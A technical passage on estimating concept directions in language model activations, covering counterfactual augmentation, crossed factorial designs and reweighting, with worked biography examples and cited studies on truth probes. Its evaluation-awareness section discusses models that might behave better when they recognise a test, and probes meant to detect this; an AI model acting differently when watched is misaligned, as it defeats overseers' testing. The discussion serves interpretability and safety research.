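Counterfactual augmentation starts from texts that people wrote for other purposes. An editor copies each text with the target concept changed, and the researcher adds the relabeled copies to the originals. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), for example, "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer" becomes "He is a father of two kids and works as a software engineer". To estimate the concept direction, the researcher fits a difference of means or a probe to the whole pool, without using the pairing between copies and originals. Natural texts are usually longer and more varied than sentences written as minimal pairs, so the estimate is based on a broader sample.

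### Pooling originals and copies

Changing the gender in all 1,000 biographies produces 1,000 copies. For example, the 450 biographies of male engineers produce 450 biographies of female engineers, which are added to the 50 already in the data.

| | Originals | Edited copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Female engineers | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Male nurses | 50 | 450 | 500 |
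| Male engineers | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Half of the women and half of the men are now nurses, so the gap between their shares falls from 0.8 to zero and the difference of means is exactly *a*. Each biography appears once as a woman's and once as a man's, so everything else that the edits leave unchanged is balanced too, and the pool's difference of means equals the average of the 1,000 pair differences.

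A probe gives different results on the pool and on the pairs. In the pool, occupation still varies within each gender, so if *a* and *b* are not orthogonal, the discriminant tilts away from *b*, as it does on any balanced data set. A probe fitted to the pair differences does not tilt, because subtraction removes occupation before the fit.

All of this requires that the copies actually change gender. If a share m of them are unchanged and keep their old label, nurses make up 0.5 + 0.4m of the women and 0.5 − 0.4m of the men, which leaves a gap of 0.8m. With 30% of the copies unchanged, the estimate is *a* + 0.24*b*.

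### Traces of editing

Edited texts can differ from natural ones in ways unrelated to gender, such as an awkward phrase or tidier punctuation. Let *e* be the average change in the activation that these differences cause, and suppose for now that it is the same whether the edit changes the person in the text from a woman to a man or the reverse.

In the running example the traces cancel, because half of the texts for each gender are edited. Now suppose that 700 of the originals are about women and 300 about men. The pool has 1,000 texts of each gender, but the women's texts consist of 700 originals and 300 copies, and the men's of 300 originals and 700 copies. The difference of means is therefore

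*a* + (0.3 − 0.7)·*e* = *a* − 0.4*e*.

If *e* is as long as *a* and orthogonal to it, the cosine with *a* is 0.93. With 900 women and 100 men it would be 0.78, the same as for the original biographies. Augmentation has removed the correlation with occupation but introduced one with editing. A discriminant reduces this leakage from 0.4 to 0.13 units of *e*, because editing also varies within each gender. Regularisation brings it back towards 0.4.

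There is evidence of such traces. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. They trained BERT, an early language model, to tell the edited reviews from the originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On edited sentence pairs from another task, it was at most three points better than always guessing the more common class. If edited biographies were as recognisable as the reviews, *e* would be about half as long as *a* in the running example, and the 700–300 sample would give a cosine of 0.98, so the leakage would be small.

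One remedy is to balance the originals by keeping 300 biographies of women and 300 of men, which discards 400. The other is to have the editor, or a language model, write a female and a male version of every biography under the same instructions, and then drop the originals. All the remaining texts are then edited, so editing no longer correlates with gender. This doubles the number of rewrites, and the direction no longer comes from natural text.

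### Swapping words and names

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "counterfactual data augmentation". They wanted a model to ignore gender, so they treated gender as a confound and gave each gender-swapped copy the same label as its original. Estimating a gender direction uses the same edit, but gender is the label, so swapping it changes the label.

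Their program swapped words from a list of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". It used part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". They tested it on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. They measured bias as the average gap between how strongly a model linked an occupation to "he" and to "she". Augmentation reduced the gap by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03, and accuracy on the original test set stayed about the same.

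The program left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, to avoid producing sentences about a male Queen Elizabeth. This rule would prevent most swaps in biographies, which nearly always name their subject. For example, the program would leave "Daniela Lopez is a nurse. She trained in Leeds" unchanged, and the share m would be close to one.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, solved this by swapping names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and matched them by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", a name many men also have. Matching on gender alone could pair the common "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in texts originally about men. Swapping names reduced gender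 bias in word vectors more than the other forms of augmentation they tried, and on average it made the most biased words 49% less clustered by gender.

They also worried that doubling the corpus makes nearly every word occur an even number of times, which never happens in natural text. They proposed instead changing each document with probability one half and keeping only one version. In the 700–300 sample, this does not help against traces of editing. On average, 350 of the women's biographies and 150 of the men's are changed to the other gender, so 30% of the resulting women's texts and 70% of the men's are still edited. The estimate is also less precise, because each biography no longer appears in both genders and its other properties cancel only on average. With the noise assumed earlier and a correlation of 0.9 between the members of a pair, 1,000 biographies and their edited copies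 give a cosine of 0.96 with *a*, while random substitution in the same biographies gives 0.62.

Word lists also produce nonsensical sentences, such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example from the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). A researcher who deletes such a copy also has to delete the original to keep the data balanced. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) uses a generative model because of the limits of word lists and name rules.

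### Human revisions of reviews and sentence pairs

Swapping words from a list cannot reverse the sentiment of a film review, so Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to revise reviews by hand. The workers were told to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers sampled 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, which is the balance that cancels traces of editing. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected every revision over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

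They did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To produce each of the two other labels, workers changed one sentence of a pair and left the other alone. Three other workers checked the result. This gave 6,664 revised training pairs.

In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. They received $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778. At the rates for reviews, revising 1,000 biographies would take about 83 hours and cost $650 before any checks.

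The table shows the percentage of reviews that two classifiers labeled correctly. One is a support vector machine that uses only word frequencies, and the other is BERT.

| Training data | Word frequencies: originals | Word frequencies: revisions | BERT: originals | BERT: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
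| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

When trained only on originals, the word-frequency classifier does no better than guessing on revisions, and doubling the number of originals barely helps. Training only on revisions causes the opposite error, because revising the texts to change their labels reverses the correlations in the data. For example, horror films get mostly negative reviews, so most revised horror reviews are positive. The opposing correlations cancel only when originals and revisions are combined. In the biographies, the 1,000 copies without their originals would give *a* − 0.8*b*.

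The word-frequency classifier's weights form a direction in the space of word counts, the closest thing in this study to a concept direction. When the classifier was trained on the originals, it gave large weights to "horror" and "romantic", which describe genre, and to words such as "script" and "minutes". When it was trained on the pool, these were no longer important predictors of sentiment. The editors had left these words in place, so they occurred equally often under both labels, and nobody had to list them as confounds beforehand.

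### Why pooling removes the irrelevant weight

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) analysed a small linear model of the effect in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In the model, a hidden common cause influences two features, but only one, the relevant feature, affects the label. If both features are measured exactly, a regression gives the irrelevant one no weight. If the relevant feature is measured with noise, the regression gives the irrelevant one some weight, because it carries information about the common cause and so about the true value of the relevant feature.

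If every coefficient and variance in this model is one, the weights on the relevant and irrelevant features are 1 and 0 under exact measurement. Measurement noise with variance one changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and they approach 0 and 0.5 as the noise grows without limit. The same effect makes a probe use occupation more when gender is noisy. Editing sets the relevant feature independently of the common cause, so the irrelevant feature no longer predicts the label and its weight is zero at any noise level.

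The biographies fit their second version better. In that version, the label causes the relevant feature and correlates with another property that causes the irrelevant feature. A regression then uses both features even without measurement noise. An editor who reverses the label and leaves the rest alone breaks the correlation in this version too.

They tested the analysis by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that editors had changed lowered a word-frequency classifier's score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the remaining words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The edited words therefore carry most of the sentiment information that also applies outside film reviews.

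Automatic editing did not yet work as well as human editing. A word-frequency classifier trained on data from each of four sentiment-reversing programs scored between 62.9% and 74.3% on Amazon reviews. It scored 79.3% with the human revisions and 74.5% with the same number of ordinary reviews, so at that time adding automatically edited copies helped less than adding more original reviews.

### When edits change only part of the concept

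The analysis assumes that editors change everything relevant to the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) models what happens when editors leave some of it unchanged. In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features of the target concept have mean y*μ*, and the features of the confound have mean y*ν*. The vectors *μ* and *ν* have length one, and each feature has independent noise with variance one.

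Least squares on the original examples gives the weights *μ*/3 and *ν*/3, so the confound gets as much weight as the target. A complete edit shifts the target features by −2y*μ*, to the mean of the opposite class, and leaves the confound unchanged. When the original and edited examples are pooled, the confound no longer correlates with the label, and the weights become *μ*/2 and 0, the ideal solution.

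Suppose the target features have two parts and the editors change only the first, whose mean *μ*₁ has squared length A. The second part, like the confound, stays the same when the label changes, so least squares gives both zero weight. The weight on the first part is *μ*₁/(1 + A).

Joshi and He measured the error as the average squared difference from the ideal solution's predictions, on test data in which the confound is independent of the label. Without augmentation the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits it is

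(1 − A) / (2(1 + A)),

which is larger than 1/6 whenever A is below 0.5. The threshold in the paper is 0.767, because the proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited features. The conclusion holds with either number: editing a small part of the concept can be worse than not augmenting at all.

This result also applies to directions. The cosine between the learned weights and the ideal ones is 1/√2 without augmentation and √A with incomplete edits, so incomplete edits match no augmentation at A = 0.5. With the earlier split of gender into pronouns and names, pronoun-only edits correspond to A = 0.64 and a cosine of 0.8. The unedited biographies already give 0.78, so changing the pronouns but not the names would barely improve the direction.

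Joshi and He then sorted the human revisions of sentence pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on 700 originals and 700 revised copies with the same type of edit, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The columns give accuracy on test examples with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
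| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Copies with a word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Copies with words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Each kind of copy helped with its own kind of edit and hurt with the others. The negation test has only 80 examples, but the pattern also holds in the larger columns. On a question-answering data set, however, training with replaced words beat the baseline on every type of edit. The harm mostly disappeared when copies made up only 10% of a training set of 7,000. Adding more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 improved accuracy on a different inference data set, which supports the explanation that the edits lacked variety.

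The revisions also strengthened a confound between negation and contradiction. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and contradictions made up an even larger share of sentences with a negation in the edited data than in the original data. On test sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited data, compared with 57.5% after training on ordinary examples.

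Edits can leave a trace in the estimated direction even when the originals are balanced, because the trace depends on the new label. If edits towards female leave the trace *e*₁ and edits towards male leave *e*₂, the difference between the female and male means in a balanced pool still contains (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2. Rewriting both members of each pair doesn't remove the problem if the female rewrites share a habit of wording that the male ones lack. The remedy is to vary the edits, for example by using several editors or prompts to change the names, pronouns, titles and family words.

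### Model-written copies

Early programs for making minimal edits often failed to change the label. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, show a positive comment on a video game in which a program replaced "Unfortunately" with "Fortunately" but left the comment positive. They instead used GPT-2 to generate new sentences, steering it towards the opposite sentiment and forcing it to reuse the nouns of the original. Sentiment classifiers trained on these sentences did better than those trained on automatic minimal edits on nearly every test, and better than those trained on human revisions on most tests outside film reviews.

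Counterfactual rewrites are less suitable for estimating a concept direction than for training a classifier. One rewrite of a complaint about a film of *Wuthering Heights* adds the director Jean Renoir, who does not appear in the original. Such variety can help a classifier, but any addition that is more common under one label than the other becomes part of the estimated direction.

Instruction-following models made the task much simpler. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 to find the words that determine the label and replace them while keeping the context. Adding the edited copies to small training sets improved smaller sentiment classifiers by about 11 points. On one data set for relation extraction (naming the relation between two things in a sentence), the copies lowered the score by 4 points. GPT-3.5 itself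 scored only 22% on that task, compared with about 93% accuracy on sentiment.

To find the cause, they inspected 100 of the relation copies by hand. The most common faults were reversing the two things being related and expressing the new relation between the wrong things. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and changing the gender in a short biography is much easier than changing a relation. But edited copies still need checking, as Zeng and colleagues' edited pictures did.

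Besides reading a sample, a researcher can run two quick tests on a pool of biographies. The first checks whether a classifier that reads only the text assigns each copy its new gender, which catches unchanged copies. The second checks whether a classifier can tell originals from copies, as Kaushik and colleagues did with BERT. If it can, balancing the originals matters more.

### Counterfactual images compared with projection

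Instead of training on counterfactuals, one can estimate the direction of the confound and project it out by subtracting each activation's component along it. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, compared the two methods on image classifiers. In one data set, the classifiers had to judge the brightness of a small square, which correlated with the brightness of the background. In the other, made from CelebA photographs, they had to recognise blond hair, which correlated with gender. The correlation held in 98% of the training images.

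Their method moves an image's representation along one direction and uses a generative model to turn the result back into a picture. Two automatic filters drop pictures that do not change the classifier's decision or that look unlike the rest of the data. A teacher then discards any remaining picture in which the edit changed the property the classifier should recognise. The rest, in which only something else changed, join the training set with their original labels. These added pictures therefore vary the confound, whereas those of Kaushik and colleagues vary the target.

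The measure is called Gain. It starts from accuracy averaged over the four groups, with equal weight for each, and gives the percentage of the distance to perfect accuracy that a correction closes. If a classifier starts at 60% and reaches 80%, its Gain is 50. For a linear probe on a frozen image model, the results were:

| | Training on counterfactuals | Projecting the confound out |
|---|---|---|
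| Square | 84.7 | 53.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 70.6 | 22.6 |

According to Bender and colleagues, the difference arises because the image model represents the confound along several directions and projection removes only one. Each number comes from a single run, but the standard deviation was about 2 points in their repeated runs with another classifier, so gaps of 31 and 48 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison still favours counterfactuals in one respect, because the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the correlation, and a researcher who had such data would hardly need the correction.

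A human teacher who reviews every picture for Q directions, M classifiers and J pictures per direction makes Q × M × J decisions. The teacher can instead judge one collage per direction, with each verdict applied to every picture made with that direction, which takes Q decisions. For two directions, one classifier and 500 pictures per direction, this means two decisions instead of 1,000. With an ordinary image classifier in place of the probe, collages did about as well as individual review on the squares (a Gain of 80.1 against 79.2), but their Gain was about a third lower on CelebA (20.9 against 32.7), where the directions were less cleanly separated.

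Varying the confound also has an advantage for the biographies. Changing every occupation instead of every gender still yields 500 texts in each group. Each copy keeps the gender of its original, so half of the texts for each gender are edited even if the sample has 700 women and 300 men. But this balances only occupation, while gender edits balance every property they leave unchanged.

### From accurate classifiers to clean directions

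Almost all of these experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers, and none measured the angle between an estimated direction and a clean one. Accuracy doesn't always reflect that angle. In the biographies, the discriminant fitted to the originals has an average group accuracy of 89.1%. The exact gender direction, which has no leakage, reaches 94.3%, because noise makes the remaining errors unavoidable. That is a Gain of only 48, which would be unimpressive in the image experiments.

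Many of the classifiers were also fine-tuned, so training changed their representations. Fine-tuning BERT on augmented data can make it represent genre less strongly. A researcher who estimates a direction in a finished model cannot change how strongly the model represents occupation, and can only keep occupation out of the estimate.

Pretraining also matters differently for classification and for estimating a direction. Joshi and He found that, on new data, BERT did slightly better when trained on human revisions than on ordinary examples (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had seen more text in pretraining, did worse (70.0% against 73.8%). A stronger model may need less help to classify well, but if nine in ten women in the sample are nurses, its difference of means still contains 0.8*b*.

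The image probes are the closest of these experiments to direction estimation, since they are linear and the network is kept fixed. For text, the closest evidence is Fabien's result, in which the difference of means did fairly well on web text with swapped names and pronouns.

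## Crossing the target with a known confound

Counterfactual edits balance many properties at once, but they need an editor who can change the target concept and leave everything else alone. A researcher who already knows which confound matters can instead collect texts until every combination of target and confound is equally common. In the biography example, a sample of 1,000 would contain 250 each of female nurses, female engineers, male nurses and male engineers. This crossed data set, called a two-by-two factorial design, removes the correlation between gender and occupation without paired texts. It also lets the researcher test whether the gender direction depends on occupation.

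### Four groups and three contrasts

The researcher names the confound, picks two values of it, fills the four groups and averages the activations in each. Let m₁₁ be the mean for female nurses, m₁₀ for female engineers, m₀₁ for male nurses and m₀₀ for male engineers. Three contrasts describe the differences among these means:

target = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

confound = ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)]

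interaction = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

The target contrast averages the gender difference among nurses and the gender difference among engineers. The confound contrast does the same for occupation, and the interaction is half the gap between the two gender differences. In the running example, where h = y·*a* + z·*b* + noise, the contrasts equal *a*, *b* and zero.

Every text contributes to all three contrasts. With the noise assumed earlier, the gender estimate has a cosine of about 0.62 with *a*, the same as a difference of means from 500 unrelated texts of each gender. Estimating the occupation direction requires no additional texts. If the groups differ in size, the researcher has to weight them to keep the balance.

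The gender direction is the target contrast plus the interaction among nurses, and the target contrast minus the interaction among engineers. A large interaction therefore means that the gender direction differs between the two strata. If the two contrasts are orthogonal and equally long, the directions for nurses and engineers are orthogonal. If the interaction is longer than the target contrast, a direction estimated from nurses alone points partly opposite to the engineers' direction.

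The typicality effect described earlier is an interaction. If stereotypical texts lie one unit further along *u*, the target contrast is still *a* and the interaction is *u*. But the four means would look the same if typicality played no part and the model represented gender differently for nurses and engineers, so the contrasts can't explain why the direction changes, although they measure how much it does.

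With 250 texts per group, noise alone gives an estimated interaction a squared length of about 1.6, compared with 1 for *a* itself. To correct for this, one can estimate the interaction in two random halves of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. The noise in the halves is independent, so the product equals the true squared length on average. In the example, the product's standard deviation is about 0.05 when there is no interaction.

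### Truth crossed with negation

Work on truth directions provides the best-documented case of a large interaction. Researchers trained early truth probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". In 2023, Marks and Tegmark proposed that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can rely on how closely the city and country are associated instead of on truth. The two are closely associated in a true affirmative statement, and adding "not" makes the statement false without changing that association.

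The correlation between truth and text probability also reverses under negation. For LLaMA-2-70B, truth correlated with a statement's log-probability at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. Pooling both kinds largely offsets this confound, even though the researcher has crossed truth only with negation.

Marks and Tegmark also found that the relationship between the two truth directions changed with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite. They then became orthogonal, and in later layers they aligned. For statements with "larger than" and "smaller than", the truth directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

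Adding negated statements to the training data made probes more accurate on other data sets, mostly on other negated statements. Its effect on steering was mixed. Marks and Tegmark added the difference of means to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true". A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements about cities raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. Perhaps the two opposite differences mostly cancelled, leaving an average vector too short to move the activations much.

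In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described the pattern as a two-dimensional subspace. One direction corresponds to the target contrast and separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The other corresponds to the interaction and also separates true from false, but the two sides swap when the statements are negated. They found both directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

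*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that codes both truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) as −1 or 1. The classifier fits a truth direction by least squares and a polarity direction by logistic regression, then classifies each statement from its projections onto the two. It detected simple lies with 95% accuracy and more complex ones with 82%, 11 or 12 points better than an earlier method.

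Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the interaction in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). The results below are AUROCs, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

| Direction | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
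|---|---|---|
| From affirmative statements only | 0.981 | 0.079 |
| Target contrast from all four groups | – | 0.954 |

The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If the two directions were equally long, the interaction was about 1.6 times as long as the target contrast. This explains why the first principal component of true-minus-false differences, computed on a mixture of both kinds of statement, had a cosine of 0.959 with the interaction but only 0.157 with the target contrast.

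More recent work suggests that the interaction is a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the interaction, which they call the polarity direction, explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found consistent truth directions only in some models, and more capable models did better, particularly with negation.

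If the target interacts only slightly with one confound, it may still interact strongly with another. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might combine several features, such as one that reverses for French text. One of the authors replied that they could not rule this out, because they could not test every change in the data.

### More than one confound

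Each further two-valued confound doubles the number of groups. Crossing gender with occupation gives four groups, adding text length makes eight, and adding tense makes 16. Seven confounds give 256. The total number of texts does not have to grow, because 1,000 texts spread evenly over 16 groups estimate the gender direction as precisely as 1,000 spread over four. But texts for the rarest combinations, such as long, present-tense biographies of male nurses, are hard to find.

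A fractional design fills only some of the groups. With occupation, length and tense as confounds, the researcher codes the two values of each property as 1 and −1 and keeps the eight groups whose four codes multiply to 1. Women and men are still balanced on each confound and on each pair of confounds. With seven confounds, the same method needs only 16 of the 256 groups.

The eight-group design cannot separate some effects. The gender code always equals the product of the three confound codes, so any effect specific to that three-way combination enters the gender estimate in full. The researcher also cannot distinguish a gender direction that depends on occupation from an interaction between length and tense.

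Smaller fractions are riskier. With two confounds, four of the eight groups are enough to balance each confound separately. For example, the women could be nurses with long biographies and engineers with short ones, and the men could be nurses with short biographies and engineers with long ones. But the gender estimate then contains the whole interaction between occupation and length. Fractional designs work well only if such interactions are small, and they can be large. In Vicidomini's model, the interaction between truth and negation was longer than the truth direction. A formality direction estimated from four groups, with truth and negation as the confounds, would include that interaction.

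### Evaluation awareness crossed with prompt format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model might behave better during a test it recognises than afterwards. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues looked for a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Their best general-purpose probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. But they noticed that the prompts it classified as tests were often more structured, and that it also reacted to ordinary users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

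Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this confound by crossing context, the target, with format. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and filled the groups as follows:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared |

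The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 ShareGPT messages.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 first sorted each ShareGPT prompt by which benchmark it resembled, and Devbunova excluded prompts that resembled none. The model then rewrote the rest as multiple-choice questions or mathematical word problems, with instructions to preserve the user's task and leave out the answer.

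Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the last token. The ordinary probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, the usual comparison in this field. The crossed probe learned to separate evaluation from deployment using all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts each layer 24 probe classified as evaluation. Results at the other layers were similar.

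| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Crossed | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The ordinary probe classified nearly all the rewritten prompts as evaluation, although their content came from real users. A more formal style does not explain this, because the probe classified almost none of the same prompts as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but kept them free-form.

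An error in the rewriting at first hid much of the effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answer despite its instructions. Devbunova calls this "answer leakage", which is unrelated to leakage into a direction. The ordinary probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. Benchmark prompts leave the answer open, so the filled-in answers had made the rewrites look less like benchmark prompts. A side effect of editing can therefore make a probe seem less sensitive to a confound than it is.

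### Context or source

The result for the ordinary probe is convincing. The probe follows benchmark format so closely that its accuracy on the usual data is only weak evidence that it detects evaluation awareness. Students paste multiple-choice questions into chatbots, so a probe for context should be able to distinguish these from a benchmark run. This weakens the objection that a model aware of evaluations ought to react to a user's question rewritten with four answer options because it looks like a test.

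The crossed probe's result is much weaker evidence that it found a direction for context. Each of the four groups has its own source, so the probe could succeed by recognising sources. The ordinary probe makes its mistakes on MuTual lines and DeepSeek-V3 rewrites. A new probe could correct them just by learning to label MuTual lines as evaluation and DeepSeek-V3 rewrites as deployment.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B to identify which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. The probes distinguished ShareGPT from WildChat, another collection of real chats, with 86.2% accuracy. Accuracy was still 83.2% after the two collections were matched on topic, length, what users wanted and how the conversations developed. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*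 (2025) reports that classifiers can also tell with high accuracy which language model wrote a text, even after its words have been shuffled. The DeepSeek-V3 rewrites would therefore be easy to spot.

The perfect score on MuTual also suggests that the direction tracks MuTual's style rather than evaluation context. The opening line of a dialogue, on its own, usually contains no sign that anyone is testing the model, so a direction for evaluation context should classify such lines poorly. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, and the rewrites are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, so length correlates with context in the crossed data.

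If only one group carries a trace *e* of rewriting, each of the three contrasts contains ½*e*, with a plus or minus sign. Crossing context with format removes the format from the estimated context direction but adds ½*e* to it.

The comparison of 94.5% with 7.2% is also uneven. Devbunova tested the ordinary probe on rewritten prompts, although its training data contained none. The crossed probe trained on 80% of the data from all four groups and was tested on the remaining 20%, so its training data included examples from every group in its test set.

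*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) avoids the format confound in estimation by using 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they announce "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The resulting directions separated WildChat messages from benchmark prompts in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. But the confound remains in testing, because the two sets of test prompts differ in source and format as well as context.

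### A design that would settle the question

Devbunova's data allow a quick first check. The four groups can be split into two pairs in three ways, two of which correspond to context and format. The third pairs benchmark questions with ShareGPT messages and MuTual lines with rewritten prompts, and corresponds to no meaningful concept. If a probe can separate one of these pairs from the other as well as the crossed probe separates contexts, the groups are individually recognisable, and the 7.2% is no evidence of a context direction. If it cannot, source recognition becomes a less likely explanation.

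A decisive experiment would start from one pool of tasks and put every task into all four groups. One language model would write both the benchmark and free-form versions of each task, under the same instructions and at matched lengths. Surrounding text, worded in many different ways, would indicate evaluation or deployment through details such as a test run or a customer's request. Source, topic and writing style would then be the same for evaluation and deployment.

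Both probes would train on the same number of prompts. The researcher would test them on tasks, context wordings and rewriting models left out of training, and on real benchmark runs and real users' multiple-choice questions. The crossed probe's error rate on deployment prompts in benchmark format should stay near 7% if it has learned context, but rise towards the ordinary probe's rate if it has learned sources.

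### Labour and unnamed confounds

The size of the smallest group determines how much data a researcher must collect for a crossed data set. In the original sample, 5% of the biographies are of female engineers and 5% of male nurses. Raising each of these groups from 50 to 250 would take about 4,000 more biographies, all of which need labels for gender and occupation. The researcher would collect 5,000 in total and keep 1,000.

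Editing is faster, and would produce the 400 missing biographies in about 33 hours at the rate Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited film reviews. Edited texts would make up 80% of both small groups and none of the large ones. If the edits leave the same trace in both small groups, the trace cancels in the target contrast, because 40% of the women's texts and 40% of the men's are edited. The trace appears in the interaction instead, so the researcher could mistake it for a gender direction that depends on occupation. Templates are even faster when the confound is as simple as the word "not".

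Crossing balances only the confounds that the researcher has named. Suppose that 60% of the women's biographies and 40% of the men's mention children, among both nurses and engineers. Even if the four groups are equal in size, the gender estimate still contains 0.2 times the direction for children. Truth probes have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested two probes trained on truth crossed with negation. Their AUROCs were only 0.070 and 0.105 when the true answers violated an instruction and the false ones obeyed it.

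## Reweighting and subsampling the groups already collected

Sometimes a researcher has labels for the confound but cannot write or collect more texts. With the 1,000 biographies, the researcher can give more weight to the 100 about female engineers and male nurses (reweighting) or discard most of the other 900 (subsampling). Both methods remove the leakage from a difference of means but make the estimate noisier. The weights have no effect on some linear probes.

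### Group weights

The standard weight for an example with target value y and confound value z is

w = P(y)·P(z) / P(y, z).

The numerator is the share of the data the group would have if target and confound were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the formula to Kamiran and Calders, who used it to remove discrimination from training data.

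In the biographies, half of the people are women and half are nurses, so each group would have a share of 0.25 if gender and occupation were independent. Female nurses have a share of 0.45 and get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Female engineers have a share of 0.05 and get a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. Male engineers also get a weight of 0.56, and male nurses get a weight of 5. Each group then has a total weight of 250, so half of the weighted women and half of the weighted men are nurses, and the weighted difference of means is exactly *a*.

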